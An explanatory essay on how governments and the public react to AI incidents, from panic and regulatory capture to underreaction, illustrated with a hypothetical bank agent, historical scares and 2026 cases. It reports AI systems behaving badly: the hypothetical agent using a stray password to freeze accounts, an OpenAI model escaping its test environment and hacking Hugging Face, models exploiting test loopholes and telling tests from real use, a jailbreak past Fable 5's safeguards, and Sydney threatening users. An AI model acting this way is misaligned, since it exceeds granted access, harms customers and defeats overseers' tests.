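# Panic, backlash and regulatory capture after AI incidents

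## Possible reactions to an AI incident, and what a targeted response is

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Governments, companies and the public can all react badly to one. A government may rush out a rule whose costs far exceed its benefits, do too little, or adopt a rule that mainly protects the companies it should restrain. Any of these can also distract from the routine fix that would have prevented the next failure. Much of the evidence on such reactions comes from accidents with earlier technologies, but 2026 also brought AI cases: an order in June against two models made by Anthropic, and a breach in July of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, by models from OpenAI.

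### One failure, five responses

In a hypothetical incident, a bank is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using other software, with little human help. The agent is supposed to reconcile accounts on a copy of the bank's data, but someone has left a working password to the real payment system in the test environment. When the agent runs into an error, it finds the password, logs in and freezes 40,000 customers' accounts. Staff need six hours to stop it. Wages arrive late and some rent payments bounce, but nobody is hurt. The story leads the news for a week.

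After the incident, the banking regulator might find the password and order every bank that runs agents to hire an outside auditor to check that no test system holds working keys to a real one. This would be targeted risk reduction because it closes the path that led to the failure, at a cost in proportion to the harm it avoids.

Parliament might instead ban AI agents in all businesses within four days, before anyone has found the password. This is panic, which means acting hastily out of fear when nobody yet knows the cause or size of the risk.

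Another possible reaction is backlash, which is lasting public hostility towards a technology or its makers. Four years after the incident at the bank, for example, a town council might still refuse to buy AI software for its library catalogue because of what happened there.

Meanwhile, the largest AI companies offer to help write a law. The resulting law does not address passwords, but it requires a licence that only companies with a 200-person compliance department can get. The established companies already have such departments, but their small competitors do not, so they leave the market. This is regulatory capture, the steering of rules or regulators towards an industry's interests and away from the public's.

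Finally, there may be no response. A minister condemns the event, press coverage ends, and a dozen other banks still have working passwords in their test systems.

Real responses mix these reactions. A government can do nothing for a year and then pass a blanket ban, or pass a panicked ban with an exemption that incumbents drafted. The terms also differ in kind, since panic describes how a decision is made, backlash describes public feeling, and capture describes whose interests a rule serves. Establishing all three does not show whether the measure's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

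### Incidents and near misses

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an incident, and Wei and Heim (2026) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. They count both harm events and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They also separate incidents from the conditions that precede them. In the bank's case, the forgotten password was a hazard, and connecting an agent to that environment turned it into a dangerous situation. It became a harm event when accounts were frozen, but would have been a near miss if a technician had cut the agent off at the login page.

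The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, instead reserves the word "incident" for actual harm and classes near misses as "hazards" (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). Its list of harms covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as damage to property, so the frozen accounts qualify. A death would have made the event a serious incident. The most severe category, an AI disaster, is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, also requires actual consequences in its definition (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026).

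The wider sense of "incident" is more useful for studying reactions, because people also react to near misses, and because a near miss gives them a chance to fix a problem before it causes harm. Many governments would never hear about a near miss. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

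### Overreaction and underreaction

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defined policy overreaction in a 2012 article as a policy that imposes social costs without producing offsetting benefits, where both include perceived ones. His 2014 paper, *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defines policy underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all.

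The 2014 article expresses this as a comparison of net benefits. The government underreacted if the actual policy's benefits minus its costs are lower than those of a sufficient and timely response it could have made. A ruinously expensive ban would also meet this condition, so the definition needs the words "slow or insufficient" to give the direction of the error. The net benefit of the alternative response is always an estimate, because nobody can observe a response that the government did not make.

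Maor then sorts underreactions by whether policymakers see the risk accurately and whether the main obstacle lies inside or outside their organisation. Officials who see the risk but work within rigid internal rules take small steps in the right direction. Officials who see it but expect a lawsuit or resistance from powerful outsiders settle for what those outsiders will tolerate. When officials underestimate the risk and their own routines dominate, the response tends to be symbolic, such as a minister touring the bank's call centre and promising support. When they underestimate it and outside players prefer inaction, officials do nothing.

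Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that many disproportionate responses are intentional rather than mistaken, largely when political leaders are vulnerable to voters. These leaders overreact to pander to public opinion or claim credit for toughness, and underreact to avoid blame, though underreacting can lead to a deliberate overreaction later. Maor also allows that a disproportionate policy can sometimes be effective. An excessive ban is therefore weak evidence of panic, because the politicians behind it may have known its drawbacks and who would approve of it.

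### Three questions about a measure

Whether a measure is targeted depends on whether it acts on the cause of the failure, how much of the risk it removes, and what burdens or dangers it creates elsewhere.

Acting on the cause of an incident is hard because AI systems do harm in different ways. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the public AI Incident Database and checked them against a random set of 200. Harm is intentional when people build a system to do damage, misuse one built for something else, or attack one. It is unintentional when the system malfunctions, the humans overseeing it fail, or it works as designed but still does damage in the setting where it is used, which Hoffmann calls integration harm. A measure that suits one mechanism may do nothing for another. For example, better security helps against misuse and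 attacks but not integration harm, and performance testing reduces malfunctions without making human overseers more alert.

Hoffmann also warns that several mechanisms can operate at once, as they did at the bank. The agent went where it should not have, someone left a password unsecured, and staff took six hours to stop the agent. The audit addresses the password but not the delay.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the expected harm from an AI system that can act by multiplying the chance of failure, the exposure, the authority the system holds, and how far the failure spreads before anyone notices. An organisation can therefore cut expected harm a great deal without lowering the chance of failure, by narrowing what the system may do and adding points at which people observe it. The audit reduces harm in this way, since it leaves the agent just as error-prone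 as before but confines its errors to a copy.

Restricting a technology can create dangers elsewhere, and the one people most easily forget is substitute risk, which arises when people or firms move to whatever replaces it. If the bank bans agents, some clerks will paste customer data into unapproved tools on their own phones. Others will do the work by hand and make their own errors.

### A simple test, with numbers

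The three questions fit into one line of arithmetic:

net value = p × e × H − C − S

Here p is the probability of the harm over some period, e is the share of the harm that the measure prevents, H is the size of the harm, C is the cost of the measure, and S is the substitute risk, also expressed as a cost. A positive result means the measure is better than doing nothing. Of two measures, the one with the higher result is better.

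Expected harm is p times H. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using it to set limits on misuse risk, the risk of AI helping someone do damage. That method separates the extra harm that AI makes possible from the harm that would occur anyway, and responses to AI incidents should do the same. For example, banks froze accounts by accident before they had AI agents, so freezes that would have happened without agents should not count in favour of an AI rule.

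We can put invented numbers on the bank example. Suppose a similar failure has a 10 percent chance of happening somewhere in the country within a year and would do $2 billion of damage. The audit prevents 60 percent of this risk, costs $40 million and creates $10 million of substitute risk. A general ban on agents prevents 90 percent (some firms will quietly keep using them), costs $1 billion in lost work and creates $250 million of substitute risk.

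The audit then prevents 0.1 × 0.6 × $2 billion, or $120 million, of expected harm for $50 million, a net gain of $70 million. The ban prevents $180 million of expected harm for $1.25 billion, a net loss of $1.07 billion, which makes it a clear overreaction by Maor's definition.

Leave everything else alone and change only H:

| Size of the harm (H) | Net value of the audit | Net value of the ban |
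|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | −$20 million | −$1,205 million |
| $2 billion | $70 million | −$1,070 million |
| $20 billion | $1,150 million | $550 million |
| $40 billion | $2,350 million | $2,350 million |
| $100 billion | $5,950 million | $7,750 million |

If the harm is small enough, doing nothing is better than even the audit. At $20 billion, the ban is better than doing nothing but worse than the audit. The ban and the audit are equally good at $40 billion. Above that, the ban is better because the 40 percent of risk that remains after the audit costs more than the ban.

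The tipping point is the extra cost of the ban, $1.2 billion, divided by the product of p (0.1) and the extra share of harm the ban prevents (0.3), which gives $40 billion. Doubling the probability lowers the tipping point to $20 billion, while improving the audit so that it prevents 80 percent of the harm raises it to $120 billion. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether narrow measures work. Some people hold that they don't work for the most capable systems, and that a broad halt is itself the targeted measure in that case.

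Raising H while holding S fixed slightly favors the ban, though. If the ban pushes people towards unapproved agents, those agents can cause the same disaster, so S grows along with H. Suppose the ban's substitute risk is a 2 percent yearly chance of the same harm, instead of a flat $250 million. The tipping point then rises to $95 billion. At 3 percent or more, the ban never does better than the audit, however large the harm.

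### Why people disagree about the inputs

None of these inputs is easy to measure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that probability depends on what counts as the event. The chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm is usually tiny, but the chance that at least one interaction causes harm over a year is much higher. If each interaction has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm and there are a million independent interactions a day, the yearly chance is about 31 percent. Both numbers are correct, so a company and its critics can each quote the one they prefer. The most consequential events, such as someone using AI to build a biological weapon, are also among the hardest to quantify.

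H combines harms that have no common unit, such as deaths, psychological distress and damage to democracy. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) acknowledges that any scale ranking them together contains value judgements. The dollar figures in the table also depend on such judgements, but do not show them.

Both uncertainties are greatest for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference defines them by capability, with no fixed threshold of computing power, so which models count changes as the technology advances. Developers add safeguards meant to keep their models from causing harm, such as filters on dangerous requests or limits on what an agent can access. They also test models for dangerous abilities and weak points before release. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International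 AI Safety Report 2026*, such tests have become harder to do reliably because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of a low p than it used to be. Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

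Much of the later disagreement over how to respond to AI incidents is about what belongs in H. Some people think the frozen accounts are roughly the whole problem. Others see a warning shot, an incident short of catastrophe that they take as evidence of a larger danger to come. They think H should represent that catastrophe, and that the accounts themselves hardly matter.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its annual output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of national output every year.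 In most of the scenarios Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of output a year even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

These sums are far larger than the cost of the bank audit. They show how two people can agree about the password, the auditor's fee and the cost of a ban and still want opposite laws, because one sets H at $2 billion and the other sets it at the loss of everyone's life. They do not show that the money should go to a ban, since Jones's 5 percent figure depends on e, the effectiveness of the spending.

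## How an incident gains public attention

An incident reaches a government's agenda in several steps. Something goes wrong or nearly does, somebody works out or guesses the cause, journalists cover it, organised groups take it up, and officials decide they have to respond. An incident can go unnoticed or be forgotten at any step.

### From the event to the agenda

AI's role in an incident is easy to miss because the fault is less visible than in, say, a bridge collapse. When the bank's agent froze 40,000 accounts, customers saw only that their cards did not work. Early reports might have blamed hackers or a botched software update. If engineers had needed three weeks to trace the fault to the agent, much of the public would have accepted one of those explanations and moved on.

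Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, went through every step. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a chemical company filled an old canal there with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The waste overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local papers ran stories about burnt children and black sludge. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, went door to door organising protests, and she and her neighbours later took coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. President Carter declared an emergency in August 1978. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which called for spending $1.6 billion on abandoned waste sites.

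The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been drafting such a law before the publicity, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to getting it passed. They also think nobody ever proved that the waste posed a significant risk to residents. An incident can therefore lead to a law while people still dispute how dangerous the incident was.

Some events push a problem onto the agenda almost at once, unlike Love Canal, which built up over years. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls these focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines them as sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or group, or suggest that greater harm to it is possible. Policymakers and the public also learn of them at almost the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to settle on a story first. A near miss that a company keeps secret is therefore not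 a focusing event.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that much depended on who was already organised around the problem. Seismologists and engineers used each big earthquake to press for better preparation. No comparable group campaigned about hurricanes, so Congress tended to discuss relief for victims instead of preventing the next disaster. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and the pictures of oil-covered birds made it hard for the industry to argue. Congress passed an oil spill law the next year, after more than a decade of deadlock.

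Nuclear accidents went differently from oil spills because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both organised and the damage was hard to see. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, opponents said the accident proved the danger, while supporters pointed out that little radiation had escaped. AI incidents look more like nuclear accidents than oil spills, because they seldom produce dramatic pictures and each side already has an interpretation.

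### Why a small accident can attract great attention

The psychologist Paul Slovic found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of how people rate hazards. Dread goes with a lack of control and the possibility of catastrophe. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic argued that accidents involving dreaded, unfamiliar hazards have high signal value, meaning that people take them as information about what may come next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can affect a whole industry.

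Paying more attention to failures of new technologies is not necessarily a mistake. One more crash barely changes the estimated risk of a technology with a century of accident records, but a serious failure in the first hundred uses of a new technology should change the estimate a great deal. It is hard to judge how large that change should be.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) gives a broader account. It compares society to a chain of transmitters that strengthen some signals and weaken others. Scientists, regulators, journalists, activists and groups of friends serve as "amplification stations". At each one, people take in only part of the information, interpret it, judge it by their own values, check their view against their peers' and act or pass the message on. Their reactions have further effects, such as lost sales, new regulations or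 distrust of other technologies. Radiation from the Three Mile Island accident was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules and reduced operation of reactors worldwide.

The process can also weaken signals. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without seat belts as serious, well-documented risks that drew little public interest. Experts can filter information too. In 1984, when the public was worried about contaminated food and water, the EPA concentrated on those two routes in its assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide. It knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but from the start the press and the public heard about food and water, not about air.

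The framework describes reactions better than it predicts them, because it allows for both amplification and weakening and so can fit almost any outcome after the fact. Its authors called it a fledgling framework, not a full theory. They also reject the idea that experts measure the "true" risk while everyone else distorts it. Kuran and Sunstein are much more willing to say that the public has got a risk wrong.

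### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. In an availability cascade, talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to talk about it. This usually combines an informational cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it, with a reputational cascade, in which people voice a belief to win approval or avoid blame, whether or not they privately hold it.

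An informational cascade can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose 100 other banks use the same agent as the bank in the accident, and their managers decide one after another, in public, whether to switch it off. At the outset, there is a 50 percent chance that the agent has a dangerous flaw. Each manager has run a private test that is right two times out of three. Managers can see earlier decisions but not the test results behind them. They switch the agent off if a flaw seems more likely than not, and follow their own test if the odds are even.

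| Manager | Own test result | Chance of a flaw, given the test and earlier decisions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaw | 67% | Switch off |
| 2 | Flaw | 80% | Switch off |
| 3 | No flaw | 67% | Switch off |
| 4 | No flaw | 67% | Switch off |
| 100 | No flaw | 67% | Switch off |

A test that finds a flaw doubles the odds of one, and a clean test halves them. Manager 3 infers from the first two decisions that two tests found a flaw, which makes the odds 4 to 1. Manager 3's own clean test only lowers the odds to 2 to 1, so it makes sense to ignore that result. Manager 4 realises that manager 3 would have switched off the agent whatever the test showed, so learns nothing from that decision. Manager 4 and everyone after are therefore in the same position as manager 3.

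If the agent is safe, the managers still end up in a false alarm like this one time in five, and about two-thirds of those who join it will have clean tests. If all 100 had published their results before deciding, the majority result would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. If the agent is dangerous, there is likewise a one in five chance that the managers will all leave it on because the first few did.

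This kind of consensus is fragile because it rests on two tests, however many people join. Suppose an investigator who is right nine times out of ten finds no flaw and publishes the result. Anyone relying on the earlier decisions would then lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 80 to 31 percent, and the cascade can reverse.

In the reputational part, people act on a belief they don't hold to avoid criticism. A manager may be sure the agent is safe but switch it off because newspapers are calling other managers reckless for keeping it on. A secret ballot would reveal this manager's real view, but it would not help with the managers in the table, who sincerely believe that a flaw is likely. The two processes reinforce each other, because observers may take an insincere statement as evidence. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, there were signs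 that officials did not believe terrorists were responsible. According to Kuran and Sunstein, they treated the rumours seriously in public because denying them would have seemed callous.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for those who set out to start cascades. Their examples include Gibbs and companies that publicise huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. They acknowledge that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. A belief that spreads through a cascade may be true or false.

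### The Alar scare

One of the main examples is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1 percent of Alar is UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year animal study. Rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar had no more tumours than usual, but rodents given high doses of UDMH had more. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated from these interim results that Alar would give cancer to about one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children, or between 4,700 and 6,200 in all.

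The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The council had planned for the message to appear in so many places that ordinary consumers could not miss it, and the plan worked. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA reviewed the evidence and estimated the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand had collapsed. Uniroyal agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year. Apple growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months.

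The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, a sixtieth of the council's figure. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein doubt that the withdrawal would have passed a cost-benefit test. They argue that higher apple prices may have led children to eat less fruit, and that there were cheaper ways to get growers to switch chemicals.

Others defend the campaign. David Rall and Philip Landrigan wrote in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that it rested on solid science. The growers sued the broadcaster CBS and lost because they could not prove the programme's statements false, which does not establish that the statements were true. Even Kuran and Sunstein call a risk of one in 250,000 "nontrivial".

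A rough calculation suggests the change was worth making. By the council's numbers, 20 to 26 million children were eating treated fruit. At a risk of one in 250,000, about 80 to 100 of them would develop cancer. If half of those cases were fatal, preventing the deaths would be worth $400 million to $500 million, using Jones's figure of $10 million per life. Washington growers lost roughly $330 million in today's money. Losses in other states would raise the cost, and if the United Nations panel was right, there was no benefit. But the change could have been worthwhile even if the campaigners exaggerated the risk sixtyfold.

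### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe hope that a smaller accident will alert everyone to the danger first, as the Exxon Valdez did for oil spills. The essayist Gwern argues that this misunderstands warning shots. By definition a warning shot does no catastrophic damage, so anyone who already thinks the danger is exaggerated can reasonably interpret it as a minor bug instead of a warning.

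Gwern gives the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which produced threats against users. Some people saw an early sign of AI systems that their makers could not control. Many others found the threats funny, since the chatbot could not carry them out, and Microsoft patched it. Similarly, people can take the near misses of the Cold War as evidence either that nuclear war almost happened or that the safeguards worked. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot may therefore be committing to nothing, because they can decide that an incident doesn't count as a warning shot unless it convinces them.

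Evidence can still be useful despite this argument. A sceptic can avoid circular reasoning by saying beforehand which event would change their mind, and why that event would be much less likely if the danger were not real. Few people do this, and afterwards it is easy to decide that the event was not quite the one they had in mind.

Some AI policy researchers prefer to talk about "risk awareness moments", after which a relevant audience is so concerned about extreme AI risks that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. The audience may be the public, but for an agreement between AI companies it may be only a few executives. An accident, a book or an impressive new model could cause such a moment, and concern may also build gradually. Even a government that fully understands the danger may fail to act, because it fears that a rival country will not act or because it thinks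 the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

### Testing the Hugging Face story on focus groups

Focus groups in summer 2026 gave some evidence on whether a real incident persuades people better than a warning does. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

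In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who heard the story no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

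The breach alarmed specialists, but weeks later most of these members of the public had not heard of it until somebody told them a simple version.

It is hard to tell how much effect the story itself had, because the researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time. They added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and they replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. They do not give the number of participants or the size of the effect. The write-up names no client, but it is advice on how to win support for safety rules, and whoever wanted that advice had an interest in finding a message that worked.

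In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The Hugging Face story made the catastrophe more believable, but the measures already had support, which suggests that people may not need a frightening story before they will accept regulation.

### The Coxon resignation and the charge of panic

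The largest burst of attention after that summer's breaches came from a resignation. On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

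Two current Anthropic employees also backed Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his stock options would have vested. Giving up the options is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

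Within weeks, commentators were calling the reaction a panic. In his UnHerd essay *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that rushed regulation is bad regulation and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. He thinks lawmakers should regulate AI's uses in medicine, commerce or defence, because there is no single thing called AI. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, in support. But in the statement he quotes, she says the government should enforce existing laws alongside any new efforts, which leaves room for new rules.

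In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) argues that the press spread an unsubstantiated claim from people without the experience to make it. He says the coverage hid a more immediate problem, the collapse of the agencies that should protect the public from corporations. He accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, and that the speed and scale of automated hacking are new and frightening. But much of his case is that software is nowhere near human awareness. The warnings Fortune quotes from Coxon are about systems that can hack anything and acquire real power, and neither requires consciousness.

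Some of what happened in September looks like a cascade. Most of the people who saw Coxon's posts had no way to check them, so the 100 million views don't represent that many independent judgements. Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence because he has inside knowledge, but colleagues who share friends and information can also talk each other into a belief, which Kuran and Sunstein call a local cascade. None of this was yet panic in the sense of hasty action, since Sanders had only promised a bill and Lind was warning about regulation that might follow.

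Bode may be right that newspapers gave corruption and deregulation too little space that week. The focus groups give a reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe must crowd out other concerns. The more successful script began with jobs, privacy and harm to children because the researchers expected people to take the risk of catastrophe more seriously after hearing about problems they already recognised.

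## Emergency measures taken in haste

Measures adopted in a panic tend to be broad, because a narrow measure requires knowing what went wrong. On the first afternoon, the banking regulator can tell every bank to switch off its agents, but it cannot tell banks to remove live passwords from their test systems until somebody has found the password.

### Probability neglect

Fear also makes broad measures look better than they are, because when a possible outcome provokes strong emotion, people think about how bad it would be and largely stop thinking about how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this effect in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

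Sunstein drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For a painful electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than 50 percent more to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

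In the bank example, neglecting probability means setting p at 1, as if the failure were certain. The general ban on agents, which loses $1.07 billion when the yearly chance of failure is 10 percent, then appears to gain $550 million. Sunstein expected governments to make this mistake too, since they answer to frightened voters. He also thought that fear is itself a harm, so a measure that calms people can have some value even if it barely reduces the danger.

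### Driving instead of flying after September 11

People can die when fear leads them to avoid one risk by taking a greater one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. To estimate how many died as a result, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month over the previous five years. Fatal crashes had stayed close to that average in the months before the attacks and rose above it afterwards. In a 2004 paper, Gigerenzer put the extra deaths in the last three months of 2001 at about 350. His 2006 estimate for the twelve months after the attacks was about 1,500, roughly six times the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

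This method attributes the whole excess to fear of flying. About 42,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so 1,500 is less than 4 percent of that total, and a change in the weather or the economy could account for some of it. Garrick Blalock and colleagues (2009) adjusted for weather, road conditions and existing trends and got higher figures of 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 altogether. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) found the increase in the Northeast, near the attacks, and attributed it to stressed and impaired driving rather than a switch from planes to cars. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 that deaths had risen most in the regions where driving had risen most. The estimate of 1,500 could be off by hundreds in either direction, and stress may explain some of the deaths.

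These travellers chose to drive, but a government that withdraws a technology overnight creates the same kind of risk from substitutes, and for every user at once.

### How blame lowers the threshold for action

An official can act too early without being afraid, because other people's fear determines who gets the blame. Suppose an official must act or wait while a threat has probability p of being real. Call the blame for needless action Bc and the blame for harmful inaction Bo, and assume that a correct decision brings no blame. An official who acts can expect blame of (1 − p) × Bc, and one who waits can expect p × Bo. Acting is safer for the official when

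p × Bo > (1 − p) × Bc

Adding p × Bc to both sides gives p × (Bc + Bo) > Bc, so the official acts whenever p is above

p* = Bc / (Bc + Bo)

If the two kinds of blame are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. The more one-sided the blame for inaction, the lower it falls.

Suppose a tester warns the banking regulator that an agent used by a hundred banks may have a flaw that could freeze accounts at all of them. Suspending the agent would cost $300 million in lost work. If the flaw is real, it would do $1 billion of damage, all of which the suspension would prevent. The regulator expects 19 times as much blame for ignoring a real flaw as for a needless suspension, so p*, the probability of a real flaw above which suspending the agent minimizes its expected blame, is 1/20, or 5 percent.

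The best threshold for society comes from the same calculation with losses in place of blame. A needless suspension costs $300 million. Waiting when the flaw is real costs a net $700 million, which is the $1 billion of damage minus the $300 million that a suspension would have cost. The threshold is 300/(300 + 700), or 30 percent.

| Chance that the flaw is real | Expected blame for suspending | Expected blame for waiting | The regulator's choice | Better for society |
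|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.38 | Wait | Wait |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.90 | Suspend | Wait |
| 40% | 0.60 | 7.60 | Suspend | Suspend |

If the chance of harm is 10 percent, the suspension costs $300 million and prevents $100 million of expected damage. The regulator orders it anyway, and may do so calmly.

One-sided blame can still lead to a good decision. If the flaw would do $6 billion of damage, society's threshold also falls to 5 percent, and a regulator who worries only about headlines makes the right choice. An official whose superiors prize economic growth above all may instead be blamed more for a needless suspension than for a failure, and will then tend to act too late.

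The model also helps to explain why suspensions are broad. A regulator that has decided to suspend one agent must then decide whether to include similar agents from other makers. If it leaves one out and that agent fails, everyone will know whose decision that was. Needlessly including one burdens thousands of customers, but they may never learn that it was needless. The regulator therefore risks little blame by adding each agent, and its threshold for doing so is low.

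An official in a hurry also has to use existing legal powers, because a new law takes months. If none fits the problem, the official will be tempted to stretch one. In June 2026, officials in Washington had both an incentive to act early and a shortage of suitable powers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters to block dangerous hacking requests.

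Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon notified Anthropic, and the matter might have stayed between the two companies. But on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

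The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy Bloomberg obtained.

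The order as written left Americans free to use the models. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

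### The government's account

The administration presented the order as a response to Anthropic's refusal to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been told of the jailbreak but said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and that the controls were a last resort.

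Officials distrusted Anthropic before Amazon's warning. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they say they had threatened the company with export controls weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. They also say that Anthropic had not honoured a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

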